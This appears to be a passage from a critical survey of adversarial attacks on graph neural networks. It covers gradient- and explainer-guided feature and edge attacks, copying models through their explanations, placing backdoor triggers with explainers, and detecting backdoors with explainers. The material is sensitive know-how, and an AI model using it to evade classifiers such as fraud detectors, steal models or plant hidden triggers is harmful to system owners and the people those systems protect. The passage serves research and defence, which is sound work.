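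$$\mathcal{F}(v) = Z_{v,\text{desired}} - Z_{v,\text{predicted}}$$

This term is zero if the model already assigns the helper to the desired class and negative otherwise. The attacker differentiates the sum over all helpers with respect to every word of every fake node, switches on the absent word with the largest derivative, and repeats these steps up to 25 times. Helpers that have already changed class contribute nothing to the sum, so the attack concentrates on those that have not. The loss of Ma, Ding and Mei has the opposite property.

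The model stays fixed, and the victims are nodes that the attacker did not use as helpers. The success rates below are averages over the possible desired classes.

| Attack nodes | Fake nodes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 49% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 6 | 84% | 77% | 91% |
| 4 | 8 | 88% | 83% | 93% |

Success rates varied widely between classes, from 55% to 95% with three attack nodes on Cora. The choice of helpers mattered much less. Across ten random sets of 20 helpers, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 3.8 points for any class, so a gradient map from a few nodes carries over to nearly all the others.

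However, the experiments do not show how much the gradients contributed. With three attack nodes, every victim also gains three links to papers of the desired class. Such links can be enough on their own, as they were for some targets when Zügner and colleagues added random links to other classes. Dai and colleagues did not test fake nodes that were empty or contained random words. The high success rates are therefore no evidence against the claim by Wu and colleagues, which concerns attacks that change only features.

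### Whole words and small numbers

These studies differ in which nodes' features change, how many features may change and what values those features can take. The table compares the studies on Cora, except for the last row, which uses Cora-ML.

| Study | Whose features change | How many | Permitted values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafi and colleagues | the target's | up to 5 | 0 or 1 | up to 23% of targets misclassified |
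| Mafi and colleagues | its neighbours' | up to 5 | 0 or 1 | up to 19% of targets misclassified |
| Ma, Ding and Mei | 27 papers' | 28 in each | any | GCN accuracy down 7 points |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 papers' | 28 in each | 0 or 1 | GCN accuracy down 19 points |
| Dai and colleagues | 6 fake papers' | up to 25 in total, plus 3 links per victim | 0 or 1 | 84% of victims misclassified |
| Mafi and colleagues | every paper's | all, by small amounts | continuous | GCN accuracy down 57 points |

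The attacks on overall accuracy change about 700 entries of the feature matrix, over a hundred times as many as the attacks on single papers. But each altered paper affects all its neighbours. If the error rate rose as much across the whole graph as it did on the test papers, Yang and colleagues caused about 460 extra mistakes, or one for every one or two changed words. So feature changes can be efficient when the attacker doesn't care which papers are misclassified, even though they are weak against a chosen target.

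Continuous features let the attacker calculate the changes from a formula. On Cora-ML and PubMed, Mafi and colleagues allowed changes to every feature of every node, but limited the sum of the squared changes to 100. They prove that in a GCN without the ReLU, the change that moves the class scores most is the same combination of features at every node, scaled by the square root of one more than the node's number of links. SepAttack, which uses this formula, lowered the GCN's accuracy by 57.4 points on Cora-ML and 43.7 on PubMed.

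Recomputing gradients over 40 small steps did better than taking a single gradient step, with losses of 76.2 and 64.1 points compared with 50.0 and 47.8. This makes sense, because recomputing avoids most of the error that comes from treating a large change as a small one.

When planned on a GCN, the continuous attacks also did nearly the same damage to four other architectures. SepAttack kept between 97% and 104% of its effect, but only 21% to 69% with binary features.

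Mafi and colleagues also trained GCNs to give stable outputs under SepAttack's changes. On Cora, this raised the accuracy under attack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered the clean accuracy by only half a point. On PubMed, the accuracy under attack rose by only 2 points. They did not test the defence against attackers who choose other changes. The 16.0% on Cora probably depends on letting the attack add fractions of words to papers, since the same budget would allow only 100 whole-word changes among 2,708 papers.

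Apart from this paper, little work from 2025 and 2026 uses gradients or attributions to choose feature changes. Backdoor attacks are an exception; *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses GNNExplainer to select trigger features. *The Confidence Trap* sketches a gradient attack on features but tests only attacks on edges, on the grounds that a fraudster can fake transactions more easily than a customer's age. The attack in *PEANUT* (2026) needs neither gradients nor the model's parameters.

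Many researchers now add nodes because they consider it unrealistic to change existing ones. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that altering an existing node requires high authority, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) makes a similar argument. This objection is strong when the records belong to other people, but an attacker who runs a few ordinary accounts can edit those profiles freely, which is the case Ma, Ding and Mei had in mind.

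## Experiments that use explainers to choose where to attack

Attackers do most of their damage by adding edges, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score only existing ones. These explainers can still identify nodes whose edges matter to many predictions, and an attacker can then add edges between those nodes. Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani (2023) tested this approach on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*.

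### Adding links between important nodes

The attacker has full access to a trained model and wants to lower its overall accuracy. The attacker runs the explainer on every node in the graph, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges for each prediction, and merges them into one mask. The nodes at either end of these edges count as "important". The attacker then deletes randomly chosen edges between important nodes of the same class and adds edges between randomly chosen important nodes of different classes.

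For example, suppose the mask for paper 1 contains the links 1–2 and 2–3, and the mask for paper 4 contains the links 4–5 and 2–5. The merged mask includes papers 1 to 5. The explainer determines only which papers are eligible, so the attack may link papers 1 and 4 if their topics differ, even though neither mask gave that pair a score.

Chanda and colleagues used $k=2$ for GNNExplainer and $k=1000$ for PGExplainer. They tested a GCN, a graph attention network and GraphSAGE, which weights a node's own features separately from the average of its neighbours' features. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test papers misclassified by the most affected model on each citation network, and by the GCN on Citeseer.

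| Network and model | No attack | GNNExplainer, mostly insertions | GNNExplainer, mostly deletions | PGExplainer, mostly insertions | PGExplainer, mostly deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 18.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.3 | 51.7 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 36.5 |
| Citeseer, attention network | 30.4 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 22.7 | 44.8 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 22.0 |

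On Cora, the GCN misclassified 167 more papers under the GNNExplainer attack and 83 more under the PGExplainer attack. On PubMed, PGExplainer barely helped the attacker, and GraphSAGE became slightly more accurate when the attack mostly deleted edges. The GCN on PubMed misclassified 38.0% of papers under the insertion-heavy GNNExplainer attack and 22.7% under the PGExplainer one.

Attacks with more insertions than deletions did more damage in 17 of the 18 combinations of network, model and explainer. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for gradient attacks.

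### How many edges the attack changed

Chanda and colleagues report that the number of edges changed by less than 5% in the insertion-heavy attacks. This figure is not a budget, because a deletion cancels out an insertion in the count. If the attack makes $I$ insertions and $D$ deletions, and $\gamma = I/D$ is greater than 1, the total number of changes is

$$I + D = \frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma-1}\,(I-D)$$

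Chanda and colleagues use a version of Cora with 5,278 links, so a net increase of 5% is about 264 links. Reaching it takes about 350 changes with seven insertions for each deletion, about 790 with two, and about 5,500 with 1.1, which is more than the number of links in the graph. They do not give the ratio or the number of changes behind the results in the table, so the attack could be small or very large.

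A comparison with DICE suggests that the GNNExplainer attack by Chanda and colleagues made a fairly large number of changes. DICE makes the same kinds of random change but can use any node. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, about 270 DICE changes lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 0.8 points. The GNNExplainer attack lowered it by 16.7 points in the tests by Chanda and colleagues. Some of this gap arises because Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained the model on the altered graph and Chanda and colleagues did not. But restricting a random attack to certain nodes seems unlikely to make it twenty times as strong, so a larger number of changes probably explains much of the rest.

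Chanda and colleagues also compare their attack with two earlier ones that changed 5% of the edges. They first subtract the differences in clean error rates, which lowers their own results from 35.5% to 33.1% on Cora and from 53.5% to 47.8% on Citeseer. The best earlier results are 32.7% and 46.3%, so the new attack seems slightly more effective.

This lead means little, because subtracting the clean error rates cannot correct for differences in the model, the stage of attack and the number of changes. The earlier results come from Meta-Self attacks on DeepWalk, which is not a graph neural network, and those attacks altered the graph before training. The other attack in the comparison, a projected-gradient attack on a GCN, reached 31.0% and 40.0%, but on Citeseer Chanda and colleagues compared it with their own result for an attention network.

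### Whether the explainer helped

In their most useful experiment, a control on Cora, Chanda and colleagues repeated the GNNExplainer attack with every node eligible and varied the ratio of insertions to deletions from 1 to 7. The attack with the explainer did more damage than the control at every ratio. Both attacks were weaker when deletions outnumbered insertions, but the one with the explainer still did more damage.

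This result is some evidence that the explainer helps, and its consistency across ratios makes chance alone an unlikely explanation. They consider it unequivocal proof that the choice of nodes matters, but several other differences between the two versions could have produced it.

The version guided by the explainer and the control may have made different numbers of changes at the same ratio. Chanda and colleagues explain that the change in the edge count varies with the size of the set of important nodes. If the control made more changes and still did less damage, the case for the explainer is stronger than it looks, and if it made fewer, the case is weaker.

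The set of important nodes may also include most of the graph. A paper with only one link receives all its information from other papers through that link, so the link should usually be in the paper's own mask. Papers with many links can also enter the set through their neighbours' masks. With an explanation for each of Cora's 2,708 papers, even masks of two edges could together include nearly every paper. If they included every paper, the attack and the control would be identical. Chanda and colleagues do not report the size of the set, which would show how selective the explainer was.

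The PGExplainer attack is probably even less selective. Most papers in Cora have far fewer than 1,000 edges within two steps, so a mask of 1,000 edges leaves out almost none of the edges that matter. This may be why PGExplainer did worse than GNNExplainer. Chanda and colleagues instead suggest that PGExplainer suits models that meet new graphs after training, whereas here the test papers are already in the training graph. Running PGExplainer with $k=2$ would help distinguish between the two explanations.

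The nodes also differ in how many links they have. A paper with many links has many chances to enter the merged mask, so the papers left out probably have few. Choosing well-connected papers worked fairly well in the feature attacks of Ma, Ding and Mei, and requires no explainer. A better control would choose random nodes with the same numbers of links as the important ones and make the same number of changes to them.

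The class labels also contribute to the attack's effect. The algorithm uses the labels of all papers, including the test papers, to decide which pairs to link and which to separate. A real attacker may not have these labels and would then have to use the model's predictions, which are correct for about 81% of Cora's test papers. Cora has seven classes, so most random pairs of its papers have different topics anyway, and the labels probably help less with insertions there than on PubMed, which has three classes.

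Even if the explainer helps, it uses a lot of computation to produce a list of nodes. GNNExplainer ran 200 optimisation steps for each paper in the dataset, or more than 540,000 steps for Cora and almost four million for PubMed. A gradient map needs the same access to the model but only one backward pass, and it also covers absent links. Chanda and colleagues did not compare their attack with a gradient attack on the same model with the same number of changes, so there is no evidence that the extra computation improves the attack.

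### Replacing part of a graph

SubgraphX explains a prediction with a connected subgraph, which suggests a different attack on graph classifiers. The attacker removes the subgraph that explains one graph's prediction and inserts the explanatory subgraph of a graph from another class. This removes evidence for the old class and adds evidence for the new one, so the model's prediction may well change.

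However, the model's new prediction after an attack may be correct. Suppose that a model predicts whether molecules cause mutations, and an attacker replaces the chemical group that causes them with a harmless one. The new molecule may really be harmless. To show that the model made a mistake, a researcher would have to know the true class of the altered graph. This problem is smaller in citation networks, because adding an unrelated citation to a paper doesn't change its topic.

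Such a swap is also a large change. Replacing a five-atom ring that has two bonds to the rest of the molecule removes seven bonds, adds about as many, and changes the atoms. Swapping other connected pieces of the same size would show how much the explanation contributes. The inserted piece might not have the expected effect, because SubgraphX measured its contribution alongside the other nodes of its original graph.

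Ingle and Pawale (2023), in *Generate Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Network*, used a different kind of map to choose nodes whose features they would alter. A class activation map multiplies each node's representation $h_i$ by the model's weights $w_c$ for a class:

$$S_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i\cdot w_c)$$

A high score means the node strongly activates class $c$. Ingle and Pawale grouped the nodes by their scores with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. They took the cluster with the highest total score for a target class, selected its highest-scoring nodes and added random noise to those nodes' features.

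The study is weak evidence for almost any conclusion. It uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and treats each image as a node. Ingle and Pawale do not explain what the edges between the images mean, so it is unclear what the graph contributes.

The aim of the attack is also confused. The algorithm picks the nodes with the highest scores for the target class, adds noise and then checks whether the model assigns them to that class. But the model probably assigned most of them to that class already. If the aim is instead to push nodes out of the class, the attack picks the ones the model is probably most certain about. The paper also describes the noise inconsistently, as random in the algorithm but as the difference between an image and the centre of its cluster in the results section.

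In Ingle and Pawale's main comparison, their method lowered accuracy by 15 points, from 87.5% to 72.5%, while three established attacks lowered it by 25 to 35 points. Elsewhere, they give their method's drop as 10% in one place and 15% in another. The classifiers in the comparison are logistic regression and support vector machines, which do not use a graph. Ingle and Pawale stress that their altered images stay closer to the originals, but a smaller change would normally do less damage. They did not add the same noise to randomly chosen nodes, which would have shown whether the saliency map helped.

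### Copying a model with the help of its explanations

An attacker needs the model or a good copy of it to run GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. Outsiders can make a copy by sending graphs to a service that runs the model and training their own model on the predictions it returns. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction. If the service also returns explanations, outsiders can use them to train the copy too.

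Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, measured how much explanations help an attacker copy a model that classifies molecules. The attacker sees the predicted class and an importance score for each atom, and trains a copy of the model to predict the same class and rank the atoms in the same order. Only the order of the scores has to match, since their sizes may differ between models.

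They compared their method with six others. Agreement in the table is the percentage of test molecules for which the copy and the original give the same answer. The rank correlation measures how similarly the two models rank the atoms. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. "Best other" is the highest figure that any of the six other methods achieved on each measure.

| Molecules | Agreement, best other | Agreement, with explanations | Rank correlation, best other | Rank correlation, with explanations |
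|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 80.4 | 87.8 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| NCI109 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| AIDS | 88.3 | 93.3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Mutagenicity | 85.1 | 88.8 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| HIV | 97.6 | 95.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Tox21 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| BACE | 62.4 | 64.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Explanations improved agreement on five of the seven datasets. The two exceptions, HIV and Tox21, have very unequal class sizes. On HIV, the best other method had exactly the same agreement in every run, which suggests that its copy always predicted the more common class. The method with explanations did better on HIV when measured by AUC, which is less sensitive to this problem, scoring 66.0% compared with 62.7%. Its copy was still much worse than the original model, which scored 78.9%.

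The rank correlations matter more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to choose which atoms to attack, because a copy can match most of the original's predictions and still point to the wrong atoms. If there are no ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that the two models put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of atoms in the same order. On NCI1, the copy agreed with the original on 88% of the predictions but on only 71% of the pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. On BACE, it agreed on 56% of the pairs.

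The type of molecules available to the attacker also matters. When Ma and colleagues used molecules from the AIDS dataset to copy a model trained on NCI109, the rank correlation was only 0.07. They did not test whether attacks planned on any of the copies also fool the original. High agreement makes that more likely, but Peng and Xu's attack was much weaker when the victim and surrogate had different architectures.

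### Searching for vulnerable edges near an explanation

In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, the attacker receives a score for every atom. Nimase, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?* that a service would more likely reveal as little as transparency rules allow. Their attacker sees only the predicted class and a list of the important nodes and edges. The attacker looks for pairs of similar graphs that the model puts in different classes, because these pairs show where the boundary between classes lies.

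Searching for these pairs is very similar to searching for adversarial examples. The method first removes each existing edge in turn. If no single removal changes the prediction, it estimates which other flips would help. To do this, it tries each flip on several randomly altered versions of the graph and counts how often the predicted class changes. Trying every pair of nodes would take too many queries, so the method concentrates on pairs in or next to the explanation. Some of these pairs have no edge between them, so the explanation guides the search to a region of the graph.

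In an example with 18 atoms, five of them in the explanation, the restriction leaves 40 of the 153 pairs as candidates and cuts the number of queries per round from about 1,530 to about 400. Any set of 40 pairs would save as many queries, so the explanation helps only if its 40 pairs contain more vulnerable edges than 40 random ones. Nimase and colleagues tried a version that samples nodes at random, but it was so slow that they did not have full results after a week. The restriction therefore saves time, but they do not compare how many vulnerable edges each version finds with the same number of queries.

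They also prove a bound on the error of the estimates. If $g_e$ is the true effect of flipping edge $e$ and $\hat{g}_e$ is the estimate from $n$ trials, then with probability at least $1-s$

$$|\hat{g}_e-g_e| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/s)}{n}}$$

With the example's five trials per edge, the error bound at 95% confidence is 1.21. The true effect always lies between −1 and 1, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require about 740 trials per edge. In practice, a few trials are still better than one. On average, the copies agreed with the original on 92.1% of graphs with repeated trials and 87.2% with a single trial.

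The copies often agreed closely with the original model. With a GCN as the victim, using GNNExplainer's masks instead of training the copy on random graphs raised agreement from 94.3% to 96.0% on NCI1 and from 60.7% to 89.3% on Tox21. PGExplainer's masks raised it to 92.9% on Tox21. The Tox21 percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 molecules, so the rise to 92.9% probably means that the copy matched the original on 26 molecules instead of 17. The copies also had the same type of architecture as the original, which an outsider might not know. Agreement was much lower on data with several classes, at about 55% on ten classes of digits.

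These gains cannot all be attributed to explanations, because the copies also learned from pairs that the method found by removing single edges, without using the explanation. The search near the explanation raised average agreement from 85.2% to 92.7%, but it could also add edges and make several flips at once.

One of the comparison methods is more relevant to whether importance maps show where a prediction is vulnerable. Nimase and colleagues adapted it from the method of Ma and colleagues, who assume that changing the unimportant part of a graph does not change the prediction. This lets Ma and colleagues alter that part and reuse the old prediction as a training label without another query. Nimase and colleagues applied this idea to every edge outside the mask. On four of the eight datasets (their text says five), with a GCN and GNNExplainer, the resulting copy was worse than one trained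 on random graphs. On PTC_FM, a set of molecules, its agreement was 59.5%, compared with 77.4% for the copy trained on random graphs.

They attribute this to labels that were wrong because changes outside the mask sometimes did alter the prediction. If they are right, neither attackers nor defenders should ignore the edges outside a mask. Ma and colleagues had better results with the same assumption, perhaps because they altered only the lowest-scoring nodes. In their tests on NCI109, agreement was highest when they treated 10 to 30% of the nodes as unimportant. A low score may therefore be a fairly good sign that changing a node won't alter the prediction, but being left out of a small mask is not enough.

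### From copied models to deployed systems

Withholding explanations may not prevent an attacker from copying the model. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, obtain part of the copy without querying the victim, then use a few queries on the most informative data. They report that this worked on eight datasets, even with a defence against copying. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, study how to recover a model from its predicted classes alone, and list evasion among the abuses an accurate copy makes possible. With the exact parameters, an attacker could compute the same gradients and explanations as the owner.

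None of these studies (Chanda and colleagues, Ingle and Pawale, Ma and colleagues, and Nimase and colleagues) reports an attack on a deployed system. Copying a molecule classifier is comparatively easy to imagine outside the laboratory, because the attacker can submit any molecule. The attack of Chanda and colleagues would be much harder to carry out, because it changes links between nodes all over the graph. A fraudster with a perfect copy of a bank's model could still add or remove only the few links that belong to accounts the fraudster controls.

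## Experiments that use explainers to place backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from tampered training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training graphs and usually changes their labels to a chosen target label. The trained model then gives the target label to almost any input that contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. A fraudster could use a trigger to make a model classify an account as harmless.

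In graph classification, the trigger is usually a small subgraph. In node classification, it can be a subgraph attached to a node or a set of values in the node's own features. If $D$ contains the clean training examples and $\hat{D}$ the examples with the trigger, training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y;\theta) + \sum_{\hat{x}\in\hat{D}} L(\hat{x},t;\theta)$$

where $t$ is the target label and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The sum over $D$ keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and the sum over $\hat{D}$ teaches it the backdoor. The attack success rate is here the share of test inputs with the trigger that get the target label. The attacker also wants the accuracy on clean inputs to fall as little as possible, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

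An attacker can run an explainer on a clean model to decide where in each graph to put the trigger. This tests a different claim from the attacks in the previous section, which leave the model unchanged. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) points out that a backdoor changes the model. Training can therefore make the model respond to a trigger in a place the clean model ignored. An importance map of the clean model can at most indicate where the model will learn the trigger most easily.

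### Why the position might matter

Suppose two words in a paper each add 1 to the score for the correct class, and the model chooses the target class if the total is negative. The attacker's trigger adds two words that the clean model ignores. Training can give each of them a weight of −2, so a paper with the trigger scores 2 − 4 = −2. Papers without those words keep their old scores. Unimportant words make a better trigger in this case because the paper already contains the two important ones, so switching those on would change nothing.

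The argument reverses if the trigger replaces part of the input. A trigger that overwrites the most important part of a molecule also removes the evidence for the true class. In the example, the score would start at 0 instead of 2, so the model would need to learn less. The better position may therefore depend on whether the trigger adds to the input or replaces part of it.

### Most and least important features

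Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, were the first to use explainers to choose trigger positions. They used GNNExplainer and GraphLIME, which scores a node's features by fitting a simpler model around the prediction for that node. In node classification, triggers placed with GraphLIME succeeded more than 84% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than 2.5%. A high success rate alone does not show that the position mattered, because a model can learn a conspicuous trigger almost anywhere.

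Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, objected that the earlier paper offered no experimental analysis of its assumptions about trigger position. They compared triggers placed in the most and least important features on Cora and Citeseer. GNNExplainer ranked each node's features on a clean model. The attacker then changed either the top 5% or the bottom 5% of features (about 72 words on Cora) in 10% of the training nodes (about 54 papers) and gave those nodes the target label. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

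| Network and model | Most important features | Least important features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.1 | 98.7 | 8.6 |
| Cora, attention network | 97.9 | 99.9 | 2.0 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 97.7 | 99.0 | 1.3 |
| Citeseer, attention network | 98.5 | 99.9 | 1.3 |

Triggers placed on the least important features had the higher success rate in all four comparisons, but only one difference was large. The standard deviations of the success rates were at most 0.3 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences. However, the success rates were so close to 100% that they had little room to differ. A smaller trigger or fewer poisoned papers would have tested the effect of position better. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point in every case, and the drop hardly depended on the trigger's position.

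The comparison also doesn't include triggers placed on random features. If those had succeeded 98.7% of the time on Cora, the result would mean that the most important features are a bad place for a trigger and that the explainer offers no advantage over random placement.

To explain the difference, Xu, Abad and Picek ran GNNExplainer again on the backdoored model. They measured recall, the share of the trigger's positions that now ranked among the most important features. Recall was usually high when the attack succeeded and low when it failed. Fewer papers had low recall when the trigger was on unimportant features, and they concluded that the model recognises the trigger better in those positions.

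The GCN on Cora was an exception. When the trigger was on the most important features, recall was high even for papers on which the attack failed. The model might have been responding to the trigger or to the paper's original words in the same positions. To find out, the researchers doubled the number of features in both rankings. Recall fell by half for the successful attacks, as expected if only the trigger's positions matched. It stayed high for the failed attacks, and the model had assigned all of those papers to their original classes. The trigger had apparently left the original evidence intact, as in the example with two words.

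The way the explainer ranks features could also have contributed. A word that appears nowhere within two steps of a paper cannot affect a two-layer GCN's prediction for that paper, and a typical Cora paper contains only about 18 of the 1,433 words, so many features probably tie for least important. If the software breaks ties in a fixed order, many papers would get nearly the same trigger, while the most important words differ from paper to paper. A model should learn a constant pattern more easily than a changing one. Comparing one fixed set of unimportant words for all papers with a different set for each paper would test this explanation.

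The attack also requires more access than a backdoor usually does. The trigger's position depends on the node, so the attacker has to run GNNExplainer on every paper they later want misclassified, which isn't necessary when the trigger has a fixed position.

### Positions in whole graphs

Two later papers repeated the 2021 attack on graph classifiers but interpreted it in opposite ways. In *XGBD*, Guan, Du and Liu (2023) put the trigger on the most important nodes, while in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) put it on the least important ones and described this as a way to avoid detection.

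Downer and colleagues also report success rates for triggers on random nodes. With 20% of the training graphs poisoned, these triggers succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 82% for triggers on the least important nodes. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 63% and 80%. In both cases the triggers were random subgraphs that replaced existing connections, so by the argument about removing evidence, important positions should have worked better, which is the opposite of what these rates suggest. But the rates are averages over many attacks with different datasets, models and trigger sizes, and nothing indicates that the two groups had the same mixture, so the 16-point difference is suggestive at best.

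*Explanatory Subgraph Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (*Neural Networks*, 2024) uses SubgraphX to choose both the trigger and its position. The trigger is a subgraph that explains a prediction. The paper presents this backdoor as more efficient and harder to notice than earlier ones, but because the trigger and its position both change, the comparison cannot show how much the position contributed.

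If the trigger comes from a graph of the target class, some of the attacks could succeed without any backdoor, because a clean model already treats such a subgraph as evidence for that class. Testing a clean model on the test graphs with the same trigger added would show how many do.

Explanations seem to have helped more outside graph learning. Xu, Abad and Picek cite work on malware classifiers in which attackers used explanations to choose which features to poison. This attack was up to three times as successful as a greedy method that didn't use explanations. No comparison on graphs shows a gain that large, though success rates on Cora and Citeseer were too high to allow one.

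### A single fake node as the trigger

In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) skip the training stage. Their trigger is one new node, such as a fake paper, which the attacker links to any paper they want misclassified. The model's weights never change, so the attack does not affect accuracy until a link is added. Strictly speaking, this is an evasion attack with a reusable fake node, much like the universal attack of Dai and colleagues. The paper provides evidence about gradient maps as guides to features, but not about where a model learns a trigger.

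The attacker has to choose $q$ words for the fake paper. One method adds the word with the best gradient and recomputes the gradients each time. Another, based on projected gradient descent, first allows fractions of words and then draws whole words at random, using the fractions as probabilities. Integrated gradients score all the words once, on a path from an empty paper to one that contains every word. The simplest method removes the ReLU and picks the $q$ words with the lowest

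$$\delta_{t,i} = \sum_c \left(W_{ic}-W_{it}\right)$$

where $W$ is the product of the model's weight matrices. A low score means that word $i$ favours the target class $t$ over the other classes. The victim's links scale all the words equally, so the same words are best for every victim and the attacker can choose them without seeing the graph.

The table gives the success rates on Cora in per cent, averaged over the seven target classes.

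| Method | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients recomputed after each word | 87 | 96 | 99 |
| Projected gradient descent | 87 | 96 | 99 |
| Model without the ReLU | 86 | 96 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 94 | 96 |

Integrated gradients came last, as they did when Mafi and colleagues used them to change words. Most of the gap comes from one class, where integrated gradients succeeded 80% of the time with 100 words and 78% with 200, while the other methods reached at least 94% with 200. Scoring every word once is a likely cause, because the scores come partly from imaginary papers with hundreds of words. The other gaps are so small that the choice of map hardly matters.

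Even a budget of 50 words is large, since a typical Cora paper has 18. On PubMed, a single word chosen with recomputed gradients moved 71 to 89% of the papers to the target class, depending on the class. Chen and colleagues did not try an empty fake paper or one with random words, so the results do not show how much any of these maps improved on chance.

### Using explanations to find the trigger

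Explainers can also help the defender. If a backdoored model bases its prediction on the trigger alone, an explainer should return a small subgraph that reproduces the prediction almost perfectly. Predictions on clean graphs usually depend on more of the graph's structure, so a small subgraph should reproduce them less closely.

XGBD, the method of Guan and colleagues, uses this idea to check the training data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and uses SubgraphX to find an explanatory subgraph of four to six nodes for each graph. The defender then adds the neighbouring nodes, in case the subgraph has missed part of the trigger, and runs the model on the enlarged subgraph. If the loss is below 0.00001, the method flags the graph as backdoored.

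XGBD was tested on two sets of molecules, MUTAG and AIDS, and one set of proteins, ENZYMES, with triggers in 10% of the training graphs. AUC measures how well XGBD ranks backdoored graphs above clean ones.

| Trigger | MUTAG, accuracy | MUTAG, AUC | AIDS, accuracy | AIDS, AUC | ENZYMES, accuracy | ENZYMES, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On random nodes | 98% | 0.94 | 93% | 0.78 | 96% | 0.96 |
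| On the most important nodes | 92% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.84 | 94% | 0.87 |
| With an optimised pattern | 97% | 0.88 | 96% | 0.74 | 93% | 0.88 |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a detector that called every graph clean would be right 90% of the time. An accuracy of 93% could therefore mean that XGBD missed most of the triggers. The AUC is more informative. By that measure, XGBD works fairly well on MUTAG and ENZYMES and less well on AIDS, where a method that ranks graphs by training loss, without an explainer, did as well or better. An earlier explanation-based defence, *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022), scored only 0.54 to 0.66 in the same tests.

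The explainer does seem to contribute. In a test of XGBD's components, training loss alone gave an AUC of 0.81, adding explanations raised it to 0.92, and the remaining components raised it only to 0.94. One of these is a special training loss, $(\ell-\gamma)^2$, which is meant to hold the ordinary loss $\ell$ near $\gamma$ for clean graphs and let it fall further for backdoored ones. The reason for that difference isn't obvious from the formula, which penalises a loss below $\gamma$ as much as one equally far above it.

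Downer and colleagues found that explanations alone were too inconsistent to detect triggers reliably. On one MUTAG graph, GNNExplainer's mask kept all six of the trigger's edges, but on a DBLP graph it dropped most of the trigger. Their method therefore combines seven measures. Some describe the explanatory subgraph, such as the model's confidence in it and how well connected its nodes are. Others describe how early and how sharply GNNExplainer's loss falls, since a strong trigger should be easy to find. One measure, the variance in node degree, doesn't require an explainer. The method flags a graph if at least two measures look unusual compared with graphs known to be clean. By design, about a quarter of clean graphs look unusual on each measure, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

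The table shows F1 scores averaged over all datasets. The F1 score combines the share of flagged graphs that have a trigger with the share of triggers that the method finds. The last column is an estimate of what a defender would score by flagging every graph.

| Trigger | Seven measures, two required | XGBD | Flagging every graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph on random nodes | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
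| Random subgraph on the least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Random subgraph, labels unchanged | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Small pattern of 3 or 4 nodes | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Changes designed with gradients | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Edges designed to evade GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

The estimate is needed because the published numbers do not fit the set-up described. Downer and colleagues say that 20% of the training graphs had triggers. A rule that requires all seven measures flags almost nothing, so its accuracy should be close to the share of clean graphs, about 80%. But its accuracy was 53% for random triggers and 13% for triggers with unchanged labels, so about 47% and 87% of the graphs in those tests seem to have had triggers. If $p$ is the share of graphs with triggers, flagging every graph gives an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$.

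By this estimate, the method with seven measures beats flagging everything for four of the six kinds of trigger, and XGBD does so for one. Both would probably score lower on real data, where backdoored graphs should be much rarer. The paper's headline score of 0.911 is only for random triggers on MUTAG, using the number of required measures that worked best there.

XGBD was most successful against triggers on the least important nodes, so placing triggers there did not hide them. This is probably because node importance changes during training. The attacker's saliency map describes a clean model, but the backdoored model has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence wherever it is. To hide a trigger from an explainer, an attacker therefore has to predict how the explainer will rank nodes in the backdoored model.

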